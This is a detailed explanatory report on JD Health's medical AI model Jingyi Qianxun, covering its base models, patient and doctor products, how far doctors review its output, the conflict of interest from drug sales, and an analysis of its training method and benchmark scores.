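# JD Health's medical AI model Jingyi Qianxun (京医千询) and its safeguards

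## What Jingyi Qianxun is and what it is built on

Jingyi Qianxun (京医千询) is a family of medical language models from JD Health, the healthcare arm of the Chinese online retailer JD.com. JD translates the name as "asking doctors thousands of times". The company announced the first model in July 2023 and presented version 3.0 in September 2026. Patients use it mostly through Dawei (大为), a free AI doctor in JD's apps, while doctors and hospitals use it through assistants that take histories, draft records and suggest diagnoses. JD has changed the underlying technology several times since 2023 under the same name, and has described those changes only in outline.

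### An online pharmacy and an internet hospital

JD Health earns most of its revenue as a pharmacy. In 2024, sales of medicines and health products brought in RMB 48.8 billion of its RMB 58.2 billion in revenue, according to its annual report, *2024年度報告* (2025). The other RMB 9.4 billion came from its online marketplace, digital marketing and other services. JD.com's group held about 67.2% of JD Health's shares at the end of 2024.

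JD Health also runs an internet hospital, which in China means a licensed medical institution whose registered doctors treat patients online. It handled over 180 million consultations in 2024, or more than 490,000 a day, according to *JD Health Introduces Groundbreaking LLM-Powered Suite* (Yang, 2025), a post on JD's corporate blog. A patient types a description of the problem and may upload photographs, laboratory reports or old prescriptions, and a doctor answers by message. *MedRealMM* (Zhou, Shi et al., 2026), a paper from JD Health and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, says that doctors should reply within roughly 20 seconds and that JD strictly limits the length of each message. It also says that the scale of the service has created a demand for AI that can help the doctors.

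In some cities the doctor can order a test during the consultation, and a nurse or courier collects the sample at the patient's home. In 2024 JD Health offered 149 such tests in 12 cities. The doctor reads the result and prescribes, and the patient can buy the medicine on the same platform.

This arrangement is convenient for patients, but it puts medical advice and drug sales under one owner, and Chinese health reform spent years trying to separate the two. In *当AI医生身后站着110家药企*, the commentator 西直门外汉 (2026) notes that product sales still made up 82.9% of revenue in the first half of 2026 and that more than 110 drug companies have launched products through JD Health. The worry is that an AI doctor would lean towards recommending medicines if JD judged it by how many patients went on to buy. The commentary adds that no public evidence shows JD Health's AI doing this.

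### How a general language model becomes a medical one

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers split a large body of writing into short pieces, called tokens, and train the network to estimate how probable each possible next token is, given the tokens before it. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the tokens that came next in the text receive higher probabilities. To answer a question, the model produces one token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. This procedure does not check whether a statement is true, so a fluent medical answer can still be wrong.

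*医疗大模型发展现状与展望* (钱, 李 et al., 2025), a Chinese review of the field, describes medical large models as the application of this kind of large-scale training to medical data. A developer can train one from scratch, but it is cheaper to start with a finished general model, called the base model, and train it further. The developer first continues the prediction training on textbooks, clinical guidelines and research papers. This data must still include some general text, because a model trained further only on medicine loses abilities it had before. The developer then trains the model on worked examples, each pairing a question with a good answer. Many developers add a last round in which the model writes several answers to one question and the training favours the better ones.

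Retrieval leaves the model's parameters unchanged. When a question arrives, a program searches a library of guidelines or papers for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. Developers can update the library without retraining the model.

The choice of base model continues to matter because it largely determines the medical model's knowledge outside medicine and whether it can process images. Anyone who builds on the base model must also follow its licence. A buyer who knows which base model was used can look up how other people have tested it.

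### The launch in July 2023

JD.com unveiled ChatRhino (言犀, Yanxi) at its JDDiscovery technology summit on 13 July 2023. It is a general language model for use in retail, logistics, finance, health and city services. *JD.com Introduces ChatRhino* (Wang and Yang, 2023), JD's launch text, says the model has 100 billion parameters, ten times as many as JD's previous large model, Vega, from 2022. The training data was 70% general data and 30% what JD called "native intelligent supply chain data", apparently records and know-how from its own businesses. JD did not say how much of that 30% was related to medicine.

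Wang and Yang described Jingyi Qianxun in two sentences of the launch text. They wrote that it was "based on the ChatRhino" and used "rapid migration and learning" across health settings to deploy products automatically. They called it a foundation for telemedicine. The launch text does not give the medical model's parameter count, describe its medical training data, report any test results or mention doctors checking the answers.

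At the summit, JD demonstrated a platform of more than 100 training and optimisation tools turning a general model into a healthcare model, which may show what it meant by rapid migration. JD said the work took one or two engineers a few minutes, when it had previously taken a team of over ten scientists a week. That is far too little time to train a 100-billion-parameter model further on a substantial body of medical text, so the demonstration probably involved a much lighter adjustment. It is unclear whether JD made Jingyi Qianxun this way.

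The medical model fit the company's wider plan. TechNode, a technology news site that covered the summit, reported that JD entered the field a few months after its rivals Alibaba and Baidu. He Xiaodong, who directed JD's research academy, attributed the delay to a preference for specialised industry models over a general-purpose one.

### From the open release to version 3.0

In the business review of its 2024 annual report, JD Health described products built on Jingyi Qianxun, including a health assistant for the public and a support tool for doctors, but gave no version numbers. In January 2025 it added two product suites built on the same model, AI Jingyi (AI京医) for online care and Joy Doc (京东卓医) for physical hospitals.

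The next change to the model itself was an open release, which GMT8 Press' *JD Health's "Jingyi Qianxun" medical model will undergo a second upgrade* (2025) calls "comprehensive open source" and dates to February 2025. Open release normally means that anyone can download a model's parameters and run it on their own machines. The article does not name the files JD released or give their location, which matters for the question of the base model.

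The upgrade in that article's title was version 2, which GMT8 Press reported on 21 May 2025. It added image input and what JD called deep retrieval, so the system could combine a patient's scans and records with published evidence. JD intended version 2 for hospital specialists. It was to offer doctors treatment suggestions tailored to each patient for cancers and for diseases of the heart and brain vessels, and a separate module was to read scans and pathology slides. No figure was given to support the claim that this would greatly reduce doctors' reading work.

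JD Health then turned to building models with hospitals, each for a single group of diseases. By June 2026 it had joint projects on digestive tract tumours, respiratory disease and prostate cancer, according to 日照新闻网's *AI赋能消化专科* (2026), which reads much like a company press release. On 13 June 2026 JD Health signed an agreement with Beijing Friendship Hospital, which hosts China's national clinical research centre for digestive diseases. They agreed to build a shared dataset on the digestive system, develop a model from it, and use the model in the hospital and on JD's platform.

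In the hospital, the digestive model is meant to pick out suspicious spots during an endoscopy and warn doctors about unsafe medication. Online, it is meant to do a first check of symptoms and monitor people with chronic stomach and bowel complaints, including their diet and recovery.

A partner like this brings data that JD Health lacks. An internet hospital collects huge numbers of chat messages, phone photographs and uploaded reports, but it performs no endoscopies. The announcement gives no details on how many patients' records go into the dataset, who controls it afterwards, or how anyone will test the model before doctors rely on it. 第一财经's shorter notice, *京东健康与北京友谊医院达成合作 将共同建设消化系统专科大模型* (2026), credits JD Health's own news channel as its source, so it is not independent confirmation.

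The article on the hospital deal also comes closest to describing what Jingyi Qianxun is built on. It says that the model draws on consultation data from JD's internet hospital and on a library of guidelines and research papers, and that JD keeps updating it. It does not say how much of this material is used for training and how much the system only looks up when answering a question.

By July 2026, the name Jingyi Qianxun covered more than a language model. A promotional article from that month, 第一财经's *埋头干大事，京东健康的AI引擎渐入佳境* (2026), described JoyAI-MedCode as the core reasoning engine of Jingyi Qianxun. JoyAI-MedCode is software that turns clinical guidelines into executable code.

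Xu Jun, JD Health's vice-president for technology products, presented version 3.0 in Beijing on 9 September 2026. The fullest account, 每日经济新闻's *京东健康许俊：跨场景、长时程是AI医疗发展的关键词，连接真实服务是必选项* (2026), is mostly about what Xu thinks is wrong with medical AI in general. Xu said such systems have no long-term memory and rush to a judgement on incomplete information. Xu also said they identify problems without providing the tests, treatment or medicine that should follow, and answer single questions when looking after someone's health takes months or years.

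Xu's remedy is to connect phones, wearable devices, clinics and homes, and to have the AI follow a person over days, months and years. JD Health sells tests and medicines, so it also benefits commercially from supplying the missing follow-up. The system is coordinated by a "harness", an engineering term for the software around a model, which determines which tools the model can call, which data it can reach, how information passes between several AI agents, and when the system stops.

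All of this describes where JD is taking the model more than what the model can already do. The press accounts of versions 2 and 3.0 give no parameter counts and don't compare either version with the one before. The account of Xu's talk doesn't make clear which of the new abilities already worked in September 2026 and which JD still had to build.

### Which base models JD used

JD Health calls Jingyi Qianxun "proprietary" in its interim results for 2026, and Chinese business media describe it as 自研, "self-developed". Developers also use such words for a model they have trained further from somebody else's base, and JD Health has publicly done so. The words therefore don't establish that Jingyi Qianxun still rests on a base JD trained itself, as JD said it did in 2023.

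In February 2025, the month of the open release, a team at the company published a medical reasoning model called Citrus. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built it on two outside models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B, which have 72 billion and 70 billion parameters. In *Citrus*, they write that they chose these models for their "foundational capabilities". They did not build on ChatRhino, which was then nineteen months old. Anyone can download one of the two versions from the Hugging Face page *Citrus1.0-Qwen-72B*, where JD Health states that it built "our model" with Qwen and that Alibaba Cloud holds the copyright in Qwen. JD Health's own permissive licence applies only where it does not conflict with Alibaba's.

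JD has not said publicly whether Citrus is Jingyi Qianxun, or which base model the deployed versions use.

The February release of Jingyi Qianxun was probably Citrus. The timing suggests a connection, and JD Health released Citrus's parameters, its last-stage training data and a test set drawn from the company's internet hospital, which fits the phrase "comprehensive open source" fairly well. However, neither the download page nor the paper's abstract and introduction mention Jingyi Qianxun. JD Health was also selling products built on Jingyi Qianxun before Citrus appeared, so those products must have run on a different model, or at least an earlier one.

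Even if Jingyi Qianxun and Citrus were the same model in February 2025, that would tell us little about what patients use now. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1-70B handle only text, while version 2 of Jingyi Qianxun reads images, so JD must have added or replaced a component by May 2025. JD's researchers published an image-reading successor to Citrus that September, in *Citrus-V* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). But the released version has only 8 billion parameters, judging by its name, and its link to the commercial product is also a guess. Wang, Gao and colleagues also report that their training method improved several open base models. With such a method, JD could change the base whenever a better one came out, and the two 2024 models Citrus was built on were old by September 2026.

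JD may have built its open release on Qwen and Llama while still using ChatRhino privately, because publishing a medical model trained from ChatRhino would have meant releasing ChatRhino's parameters too. The release is therefore weak evidence that JD had dropped ChatRhino from its products, but it shows that JD Health's researchers were willing to build medical AI on a competitor's model.

The published test results may come from a different model than the one in the working product, which makes them hard for a hospital or regulator to rely on. Anyone can download Citrus and repeat its tests, but the results apply to Dawei or Joy Doc only to the extent that their underlying models resemble Citrus, and only JD knows how similar they are.

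## What it does for patients and doctors, and where a human takes over

Several products use Jingyi Qianxun, some for patients and some for doctors and hospitals. With most of the professional tools, a doctor or dietitian sees the AI's output before it affects anyone's treatment. The patient products usually send the answer straight to the patient, who decides what to do with it.

### What patients use

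Patients describe their symptoms to Dawei, which asks further questions, comments on the likely problem and suggests what to do. It can also read the results of tests booked through JD. *AI赋能千行百业一线观察│AI诊疗（上）* (杨, 2026), a feature for the website of the state news agency Xinhua, lists Dawei's tasks as answering routine questions, taking histories and analysing symptoms at any hour. JD added a memory for long-term health records in the first half of 2026, according to JD Health's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). After Dawei responds, the patient decides what to do next and can consult a doctor online, but neither account describes a doctor reading Dawei's answer before the patient does.

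Triage has a narrower purpose. The patient describes the problem, and the software picks a department or doctor, or advises whether an online consultation would be enough. The doctor who receives the patient then takes over and can correct a bad match, but by then the patient has lost time. Yang says triage is 99.5% accurate but doesn't explain how JD measured this.

The AI pharmacist's role is less clear. Dao Insights' *JD.com doubles down on healthcare with 1,000 AI doctors*, from July 2025, mentions only "chemist tasks" and says people had seen JD's AI general practitioner and chemist as little different from ordinary chatbots. Presumably a customer asks about a medicine and gets an explanation of how to use it. The article does not mention a licensed pharmacist reading the answers or a way for the customer to reach one.

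Each doctor digital twin is an AI agent that JD models on a real doctor's knowledge, reasoning and way of talking to patients. It handles questions between appointments, explains the disease and reminds patients to take their medicine. According to 杨, the twins mainly serve people with chronic illnesses and those returning for follow-up. Dao Insights reports that they can also help patients buy medicines and supplements and book check-ups. A patient who sees a familiar doctor's name on the screen may well assume that the doctor is following the conversation, but these accounts don't establish whether that is so.

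### What online doctors use

JD's diagnosis assistant works alongside doctors at its internet hospital. It reads what the patient has written, drafts the medical record and offers diagnostic support, and the doctor answers the patient. Yang reports that version 2.0 raised the efficiency of record writing by 120%, but doesn't define efficiency. If it means records per hour, a doctor could write more than twice as many. Doctors who work with JD said AI lets them take three to five more complex cases a day, though Yang got this claim through the company.

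Having a doctor involved is a safeguard only if the doctor has time to check the draft. JD's doctors are expected to reply within about 20 seconds, which is enough time to read and approve a short draft but hardly enough to notice something the software's questions didn't cover.

Zhiyi (知医), which JD launched in January 2026, is a literature tool. A doctor types a clinical question or uploads an image or a PDF, and Zhiyi returns a structured answer with supporting passages. By September it drew on more than 50 million medical documents and 160,000 drug leaflets, according to 每日财报's *国内闭环，海外拓展* (2026), an article that follows JD's presentation at a Beijing trade fair. The same article says that Zhiyi has served over a million doctors and that a partner's network makes it available to three million more in villages and small clinics, though many of them may not use it. Zhiyi is free, and JD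 has built it into the online doctors' normal workflow. Of all the products, it leaves the clearest role for the human, since the doctor asks the question and can read the evidence before deciding.

### Joy Doc in a Wenzhou hospital

Joy Doc's most fully described deployment is at the First Affiliated Hospital of Wenzhou Medical University, which handles about 7.18 million outpatient and emergency visits a year. 财经杂志's *京东的AI医疗，如何在三甲医院触达医疗核心？* (2026), a favourable account, covers the project from the partnership agreement of December 2023. From April 2024, patients could describe their complaint by voice or text, and the AI would match them to a department and doctor. Another component takes a basic history before the doctor sees them. After the visit, patients receive a list of what happened and can ask the AI follow-up questions for 48 hours.

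The nutrition service is more involved in treatment. The hospital's nutrition department has only a dozen or so people, and the information they need is spread across case notes, laboratory results, nursing records and diet histories. The AI summarises the patient's record, screens for malnutrition, estimates nutritional needs, chooses a level of treatment and drafts a plan with products, amounts and times. A doctor or clinical dietitian must confirm the plan before the hospital uses it. Once the patient is home, the software sends daily reminders, tracks weight and grip strength, answers questions about food, and prompts the patient to reorder the products, which JD can deliver, when supplies run low.

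According to hospital data, nearly 100% of patients were screened, 35% were found to be at risk, and dietitians' efficiency rose by 50%. These figures measure coverage and efficiency, but not whether patients recovered better or how often dietitians changed the AI's plans. The rate of changes would help show how closely dietitians review the plans, because a small department confirming them for a third of a very large hospital's patients could easily start approving them without scrutiny.

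In the hospital's weight-management service, the AI searches records for people at risk and contacts them. The hospital says more than 40% of the high-risk group came in for treatment. 每日财报 reported that by September 2026 the system had covered over 2.45 million patient visits and the wider outpatient service had handled 9.1 million. One person can account for many visits.

### The child with a fever

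At the September 2026 trade fair, JD used a family's experience to show how its services work together. A child had a fever, and the mother opened Dawei before deciding whether to go to hospital. The table is based on 每日财报's account.

| Step | What happened | Licensed doctor or pharmacist shown? |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Dawei asked the mother several rounds of questions | No |
| Choice of test | Dawei suggested a nucleic acid test, which detects a germ's genetic material | No doctor shown ordering it |
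| Sampling | A "professional" came to the home | Qualification not given |
| Result | The report reached the app two hours later and Dawei interpreted it | No |
| Treatment | Dawei suggested medication | No |
| Purchase | The mother bought the medicine online and JD delivered it | No pharmacist shown checking the order |

A doctor may have approved the test and a pharmacist may have checked the order, and JD may simply have left both steps out of its promotional story. If the medicine was an ordinary fever remedy, the mother could have bought it without a prescription, but an antiviral would have needed one. The account doesn't name the drug or give the child's age and weight, which affect both the dose and how worrying the fever is. A very young baby with a fever should see a doctor quickly, even without other symptoms.

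In the same article, JD does give an example of doctors treating a very ill patient. An old man with chronic lung disease had also had a heart attack, and his blood oxygen was only 90% after he left hospital. His family had a video consultation with a respiratory specialist, who changed his medicines and recommended a ventilator. A nurse set it up at his home under the doctor's remote guidance, and the doctor kept adjusting the treatment using the machine's data.

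But somebody first has to recognise which kind of patient this is. The old man arrived with a diagnosis and a measurement, whereas the child had a fever, which is usually harmless but occasionally the start of something serious. In the story, only the mother and Dawei were in a position to tell the difference. Xu Jun's complaint about hasty judgements, reported by 每日经济新闻, applies here too. To be safe, this service would need firm rules for sending a child to a doctor, and JD's story doesn't mention any.

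### How many people use it, and what they think of it

The AI Jingyi suite had served over 50 million users by the end of June 2025, according to Dao Insights. JD tends to report Dawei's own usage as growth rates. Dawei had more users in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to 澎湃新闻's *京东健康AI医生“大为”亮相WAIC 2026* (2026). JD Health reported nearly fourfold growth during the "618" shopping festival in June, and by September it was reporting nearly fivefold growth for the year. Daily interactions rose more than fivefold in the third quarter, according to 西直门外汉, citing JD's results.

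None of these figures gives the number of people using Dawei, and they don't all measure the same thing. A person who asks ten questions could count as one user and ten interactions. Wen reports in *JD Health's latest annual results* that Dawei had completed hundreds of millions of interactions by the end of 2025. That shows heavy use, but not how many patients use it.

JD's internet hospital handles more than 500,000 online consultations a day in total, according to 财经网's *AI让医患温暖加速传递！* (2026), and was already handling nearly as many in 2024. Athni (2026), in *China’s AI-Enabled Consumer Health Ecosystems*, gives this widely quoted figure as JD Health's daily AI consultations, but seems to have mistaken the hospital's total for the AI's. The figure therefore probably doesn't measure the use of Dawei.

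JD had more than 1,500 digital twins in June 2026 and more than 3,500 "expert agents" in September. The increase may be real growth, but the new name might also cover agents that JD would not have called digital twins in June.

JD puts satisfaction with Dawei above 98%, but the articles that repeat this figure give no details of whom JD asked, when, or how many answered. Patients can judge whether the service was quick, polite and easy to understand, but most have no way of judging whether the advice was right. Most feverish children get better whatever their parents do, and those parents will be pleased. Somebody whom the AI has wrongly reassured will also be pleased, at least on the day they give the rating. JD reported 98.4% satisfaction for its internet hospital's consultations in 2024, so the score barely distinguishes the AI doctor from the service that human doctors provide.

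### Who makes the diagnosis

JD says the AI gives reference advice, does not issue diagnoses and leaves the core medical work to doctors. 杨 reports the same boundary for another company, Future Doctor. Its founder, Wang Shirui, also says that human doctors review all of the AI's output and carry the final responsibility, a promise 杨 does not quote from JD.

Some product descriptions are hard to reconcile with JD's boundary. In September 2025 the company launched "AI Hospital 1.0", which combines AI general practitioners, pharmacists and nutritionists with the digital twins. Caixin's *China’s JD.com Launches ‘AI Hospital’ to Bring Virtual Doctors in Patients’ Pockets* (2025) describes services "ranging from symptom checks to prescriptions and home testing". A patient can therefore go from an AI conversation to a prescription inside one product, and may not notice when a doctor becomes involved.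 The description doesn't prove that the AI prescribes, since JD's internet hospital has human doctors who can, and China's 2022 Rules forbid AI from generating prescriptions automatically.

The interim results also describe "AI-powered diagnostic tools" for allergies and scars. In the fever case, Dawei read a test result and recommended medication for a particular child. JD may classify that as reference advice, but a parent would reasonably take it as a diagnosis and a treatment recommendation.

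The company's chief executive, Cao Dong, was less cautious in August 2026, telling investors through an interpreter that Dawei "has gradually been replacing the consultations with a human or physician" (JD Health, *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Cao also said that physicians would do a final check of the results and that AI could not replace top doctors in complex cases. The interpreter's English leaves it unclear whether physicians already do this check or whether it is a plan.

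Dawei can replace consultations and still leave doctors in charge if a doctor checks what it tells people. The Wenzhou nutrition service includes such a check, and JD names who performs it. For Dawei, JD has said that doctors stay in charge but has not shown a similar check, and its own showcase example goes from symptom to medicine without one.

### When the adviser also sells the medicine

Dawei is free, though every conversation uses computing power. A company that sold only AI would find this hard to sustain, but JD Health can recover the cost if enough users go on to pay for consultations or medicine. On the August call, the chief financial officer, Deng Hui, said that Dawei's growing user base was driving higher "product purchase conversion", the share of people who go on to buy. But Cao said on the same call that AI had not yet contributed significantly to drug retailing.

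第一财经 reported that JD's management told investors in March 2026 that its AI shopping guide was better than human staff at turning shoppers into buyers. A shopping guide is a different product from an AI doctor and is meant to sell, but the remark shows that JD measures at least one of its AI products by sales. 第一财经 also approvingly described the whole business as a funnel, with free tools at the top to attract users and the medicine supply chain at the bottom.

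If JD also judged Dawei by conversion, the effect could be very hard to detect, because each answer could be medically defensible on its own. Besides recommending medicine too readily, such a system might mention certain drugs more often or favour one of several similar treatments, as 西直门外汉 suggests. An investigator would have to compare thousands of answers, check how often Dawei advised buying nothing, and see the targets that JD sets for the people who run it. There is no public evidence that JD's AI behaves this way.

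Doctors' tools and hospital services can carry the same conflict of interest. 东方财富网's *从“给建议”到“交付成果”，京东健康Medwork重塑医生AI助手* (2026) reported that JD presented MedWork, an AI workbench for doctors, at a pharmaceutical digital marketing conference in October 2026. Cao has said that JD can also offer its AI products to drug companies. At Wenzhou, according to 第一财经, the nutrition service turned a department that cost the hospital money into one that brings money in. Malnourished patients may well be better off, but the hospital and JD both gain when the software recommends another supply.

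JD answers that advice alone often leaves people stuck. Someone who learns that they need a test must find a clinic that offers it, travel there, wait, return for the result and then find a pharmacy. By September 2026 JD offered 425 tests, more than 160 of them at home, across 27 cities, and it could book CT and MRI scans in 15. It said its rapid medicine delivery took 28 minutes on average. Athni points out that China has just over four million physicians for more than 1.4 billion people, with the better hospitals concentrated in cities. Having one company arrange everything helps old people who can barely leave home and patients who need the same drug every month, as 西直门外汉 also accepts.

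That is a good argument for connecting the services, and the old man with the ventilator illustrates it well, but JD can connect them without rewarding its medical AI for sales. 西直门外汉 proposes that JD keep drug revenue out of the AI's performance targets, record who controls its medical knowledge, bar the commercial side from influencing answers, and treat partners' drugs the same as their competitors'. JD could do all of this and still deliver medicine to patients' homes. JD has not published separate figures for how often its medical AI leads to a drug purchase, so outsiders cannot check whether the advice changes when JD has something to sell.

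## How JD tries to make the model accurate, and what the tests show

JD Health has taken two main approaches to accuracy. In early 2025, its researchers trained a language model, Citrus, to reason more like a doctor. In 2026, they developed JoyAI-MedCode, which moved some decisions from the language model to ordinary software. Most of the published scores are for Citrus, which may not be the model that answers patients.

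### Training Citrus

Wang and colleagues first trained their two base models further on text prediction, using about 200 billion tokens, roughly 30% of them medical. The medical text came from websites, textbooks, guidelines and research papers, including more than a million PDF files. Textbooks were the best material but the scarcest, so the team used a language model to generate many extra questions from them. During training, software tracked how badly the model predicted text from each source and drew more from the sources it still predicted poorly, on the theory that it had more to learn from them.

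JD then fine-tuned Citrus on worked examples in three stages. The first used about 7 million simple instructions and the second 1.4 million harder ones, including long conversations. After these two stages, the Llama version of Citrus scored 77.1% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions, slightly below the 78.4% scored by Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama. The third stage used only about 60,000 long chains of reasoning and raised the score to 84.1%. Doubling the number of examples didn't raise it further.

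Doctors rarely write out their full reasoning, so the team had to generate those chains. They took exam questions with known answers, removed the answer options, and kept mostly the questions that other language models had got wrong. Two "experts", both of them language models with different instructions, then worked through each question in a loop:

1. The reasoning expert lists the known facts and some possible diagnoses.
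2. It tries to build a logical path from the facts to one of those diagnoses.
3. The reflection expert, whose instructions include the correct answer, marks the step as valid or invalid and gives a hint without revealing the answer.
4. The reasoning expert tries again with that feedback until it has discussed every diagnosis, and then ranks them.
5. If it still can't settle on one, it asks for more information and starts again.

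A language model then rewrites the useful steps as one person's train of thought, with words like "wait" and "therefore".

Using the answer key keeps many wrong arguments out of the training data and costs far less than paying doctors to write 60,000 explanations. But a reviewer that already has the answer can steer the reasoning towards it. Some examples may therefore contain neat reasoning to a diagnosis that the facts alone didn't justify, and Citrus would learn to imitate those too. The rise in exam scores doesn't show whether this happened, because exam marks depend only on the final answer.

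The last step was preference training. The model generated 20 varied answers to each question, and the team kept the questions that had both right and wrong answers. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored the answers, and the team paired the best correct answer with a low-scoring wrong one. Training on about 50,000 such pairs made the correct answer more probable relative to the wrong one. The method compares the average log-probability per token, so longer answers gain no advantage. About 5,000 of the pairs were not about medicine, and including them gave the best result, 88.9% on MedQA.

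That figure probably overstates the model's ability. Wang and colleagues used MedQA as their "North star" when choosing between training set-ups, and they built the reasoning examples from questions in datasets like MedQA. JD's own test, JMED, resembles the training material less and better reflects what JD's patients ask about.

### What the JMED scores mean

JMED is based on anonymised conversations between doctors and patients at JD's internet hospital. The team kept consultations that followed a standard diagnostic routine, removed near-duplicates, and had a language model condense each one into a medical record. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, turned the records into exam questions. Each of the 1,000 questions has 21 options, including "None of the above", so guessing would score under 5%.

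Doctors checked the questions at three levels. Two doctors from each of 15 departments did the first review, experienced physicians repeated it, and chief physicians did a final audit. They looked for wrong diagnoses, options that overlapped with the correct one, and questions without enough information to reach the answer.

The table shows the main scores from early 2025, as reported by Wang and colleagues, with the sampling error added.

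| Model | JMED score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 71.6% | 68.8–74.4% |
| Citrus, Llama version | 68.4% | 65.5–71.3% |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 66.8% | 63.9–69.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.7% | 63.8–69.6% |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 64.4% | 61.4–67.4% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 55.9% | 52.8–59.0% |

The ranges account for chance in which 1,000 questions the test happened to include. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For Citrus, this is √(0.684 × 0.316 / 1,000), or about 0.0147, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 2.9 percentage points either way.

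Citrus beat Qwen by 1.7 points, or 17 questions. Both models answered the same questions, so the significance of that lead depends on how many questions only one of them got right. A lead of 17 would pass the usual 5% significance test only if there were about 75 such questions or fewer. Wang and colleagues don't give the number, but it is probably higher than 75, because the two models are different and each got more than 300 questions wrong. Citrus's lead may well be due to chance, and so may o1-preview's lead over Citrus.

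The 12.5-point gain over Llama is much too large to be chance, so the training clearly improved that model. Some of the gain may come from better Chinese, since the training text included several large Chinese collections. Alibaba's general model, Qwen, did about as well on JMED without any of JD's medical training, so a hospital choosing a model in early 2025 would have had little reason to prefer Citrus to plain Qwen based on this test. Wang and colleagues give no JMED score for the Qwen version of Citrus, which is the one on the Hugging Face page.

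JMED also draws about 83% of its cases from people aged 21 to 40. This matches who uses online consultations, but it leaves only about 170 questions about anyone younger or older. The margin of error on 170 questions would be about ±7 points, so the score is weak evidence of how Citrus would handle a child with a fever or an old man with lung disease.

Choosing from a list is also easier than questioning a patient, because the options include the correct diagnosis, which the model might never have considered on its own. Because the doctors checked that each question contained enough information, JMED hardly tests whether a model notices when it needs to ask for more, as it would need to if a patient typed only "my stomach hurts."

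In an appendix, Wang and colleagues state that Citrus may produce false information and is "not suitable for real-world applications", and they don't permit its use in clinics. JD Health had launched the AI Jingyi products a month earlier. If those products ran on a model similar to Citrus, JD needed much better evidence than this paper to justify the launch.

### Turning guidelines into code

In July 2026, JD Health presented version 2.0 of JoyAI-MedCode, software that turns clinical guidelines into code. According to 第一财经, the software runs this code to produce its advice, and the guidelines include cancer guidelines from the US National Comprehensive Cancer Network and the Chinese Society of Clinical Oncology. JoyAI-MedCode is supposed to stop at the step where it gets stuck, whereas some evidence-based models force out a conclusion and then look for evidence to support it, according to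 Liu Siyuan, who leads JD Health's algorithm work.

A small, invented rule for a child with a fever illustrates how this works. It is not JD's code or medical advice.

```
1. Age missing?             Stop and ask for the age.
2. Temperature missing?     Stop and ask for the temperature.
3. Temperature under 38°C?  Advise: watch the child at home.
4. Age under 3 months?      Advise: see a doctor today.
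5. Days of fever missing?   Stop and ask how long.
6. Fever for 3 days or more? Advise: see a doctor within a day.
7. Otherwise                Advise: rest, fluids, check tomorrow.
```

Suppose a mother reports that her child has a temperature of 38.4°C but doesn't give the child's age. A language model might assume an older child and suggest rest, but the code stops at line 1. If she then says the child is two months old, the code reaches line 4 and sends them to a doctor. The same inputs always produce the same advice, and a doctor who disagrees can see which line produced it.

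But suppose the baby is 11 weeks old and the software records 11 months. If the fever began that morning, the code runs without error and returns the advice to stay at home. Or suppose the patient is a four-year-old having chemotherapy, for whom a fever can be an emergency. The rule doesn't require information about chemotherapy, so the code doesn't stop and returns the same advice. The code stops for missing information only if the people who wrote the rule thought to require it. Errors can also enter when someone translates a guideline into code, or when nobody updates the code after the guideline changes.

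第一财经's article gives no test results for the engine and doesn't explain who checks the compiled guidelines. A consultancy wrote the text and helped organise the award it celebrates, so the article is poor evidence that the engine works. The general idea dates back at least to the 1990s and has better evidence behind it. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, built a system of this type independently of JD. A language model reads the patient's record and fills in fixed fields, code applies the guideline, and the language model writes up the result.

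On a benchmark that requires a decision path and a conclusion, the code-based system reached the guideline's conclusion in 96.3% of cases. The best method that left the decision to the same language model did so in 83.7%. On a multiple-choice benchmark, the advantage was less than half a point, partly because the guideline often left several options open.

The weak point was reading the records. Lu and colleagues also used 1,000 lung cancer cases in which the system first had to work out the cancer's stage, meaning how far it had grown and spread. Even with the best of three language models, it got the stage exactly right in only about 30% of cases, though that was still better than every rival method. Treatment rules depend heavily on the stage, so a wrong stage makes correct code apply the wrong rules. These models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and JD may well use one that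 reads records better. JD would still need to publish how accurately its system fills in the fields, because the code can't correct them.

### Triage and the MedBench rankings

*JD Health Introduces Groundbreaking LLM-Powered Suite* reports 99.5% triage accuracy but doesn't say how it was measured. The figure could mean that independent doctors agreed with the choice of department, or only that few patients asked to switch.

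MedBench, a Chinese benchmark for medical AI led by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, offers a rough comparison. Version 5.0 includes a task in which a model reads a conversation about symptoms and must pick the right department from a list. *MedBench v5* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 54.5% and 73.5% for nine leading general models, and 82.5% for a small medical model from Google. JD's task may be easier, with fewer departments or more routine complaints, but a gap this large needs an explanation. Even at 99.5% accuracy, if the software had sorted all of the roughly 490,000 daily consultations of 2024, it would have sent about 2,450 people a day to the wrong department.

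JD also points to its MedBench rankings. In June 2026 日照新闻网 reported that Jingyi Qianxun had come first on both the language board and the multimodal board, which covers images as well as text. The article gives no scores, date or MedBench version. The rankings could be from version 5.0, which came out that month, or from the previous version, which *MedBench v4* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) had described only in November 2025.

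According to 第一财经, JD Health built version 5.0 jointly with the laboratory. One of its test sets, MedRealMM, consists of real consultations from JD's internet hospital. Companies often help build benchmarks, and JD has data that few others could supply. But if JD ranked first on version 5.0, that would mean less than if a competitor did, because JD's developers may have seen the questions or trained on very similar conversations. The paper by Ding and colleagues lists only authors from the laboratory, and its main results don't include a JD model.

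Small differences in the rankings mean little. A computer marks most of the open-ended answers, and Ding and colleagues compared its marks with those of human raters on 440 answers. The agreement was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Nine leading models scored between 65.9 and 69.2 on the text tasks, which is too close for such rough marking to separate them reliably. Liu said in July that topping leaderboards isn't very hard.

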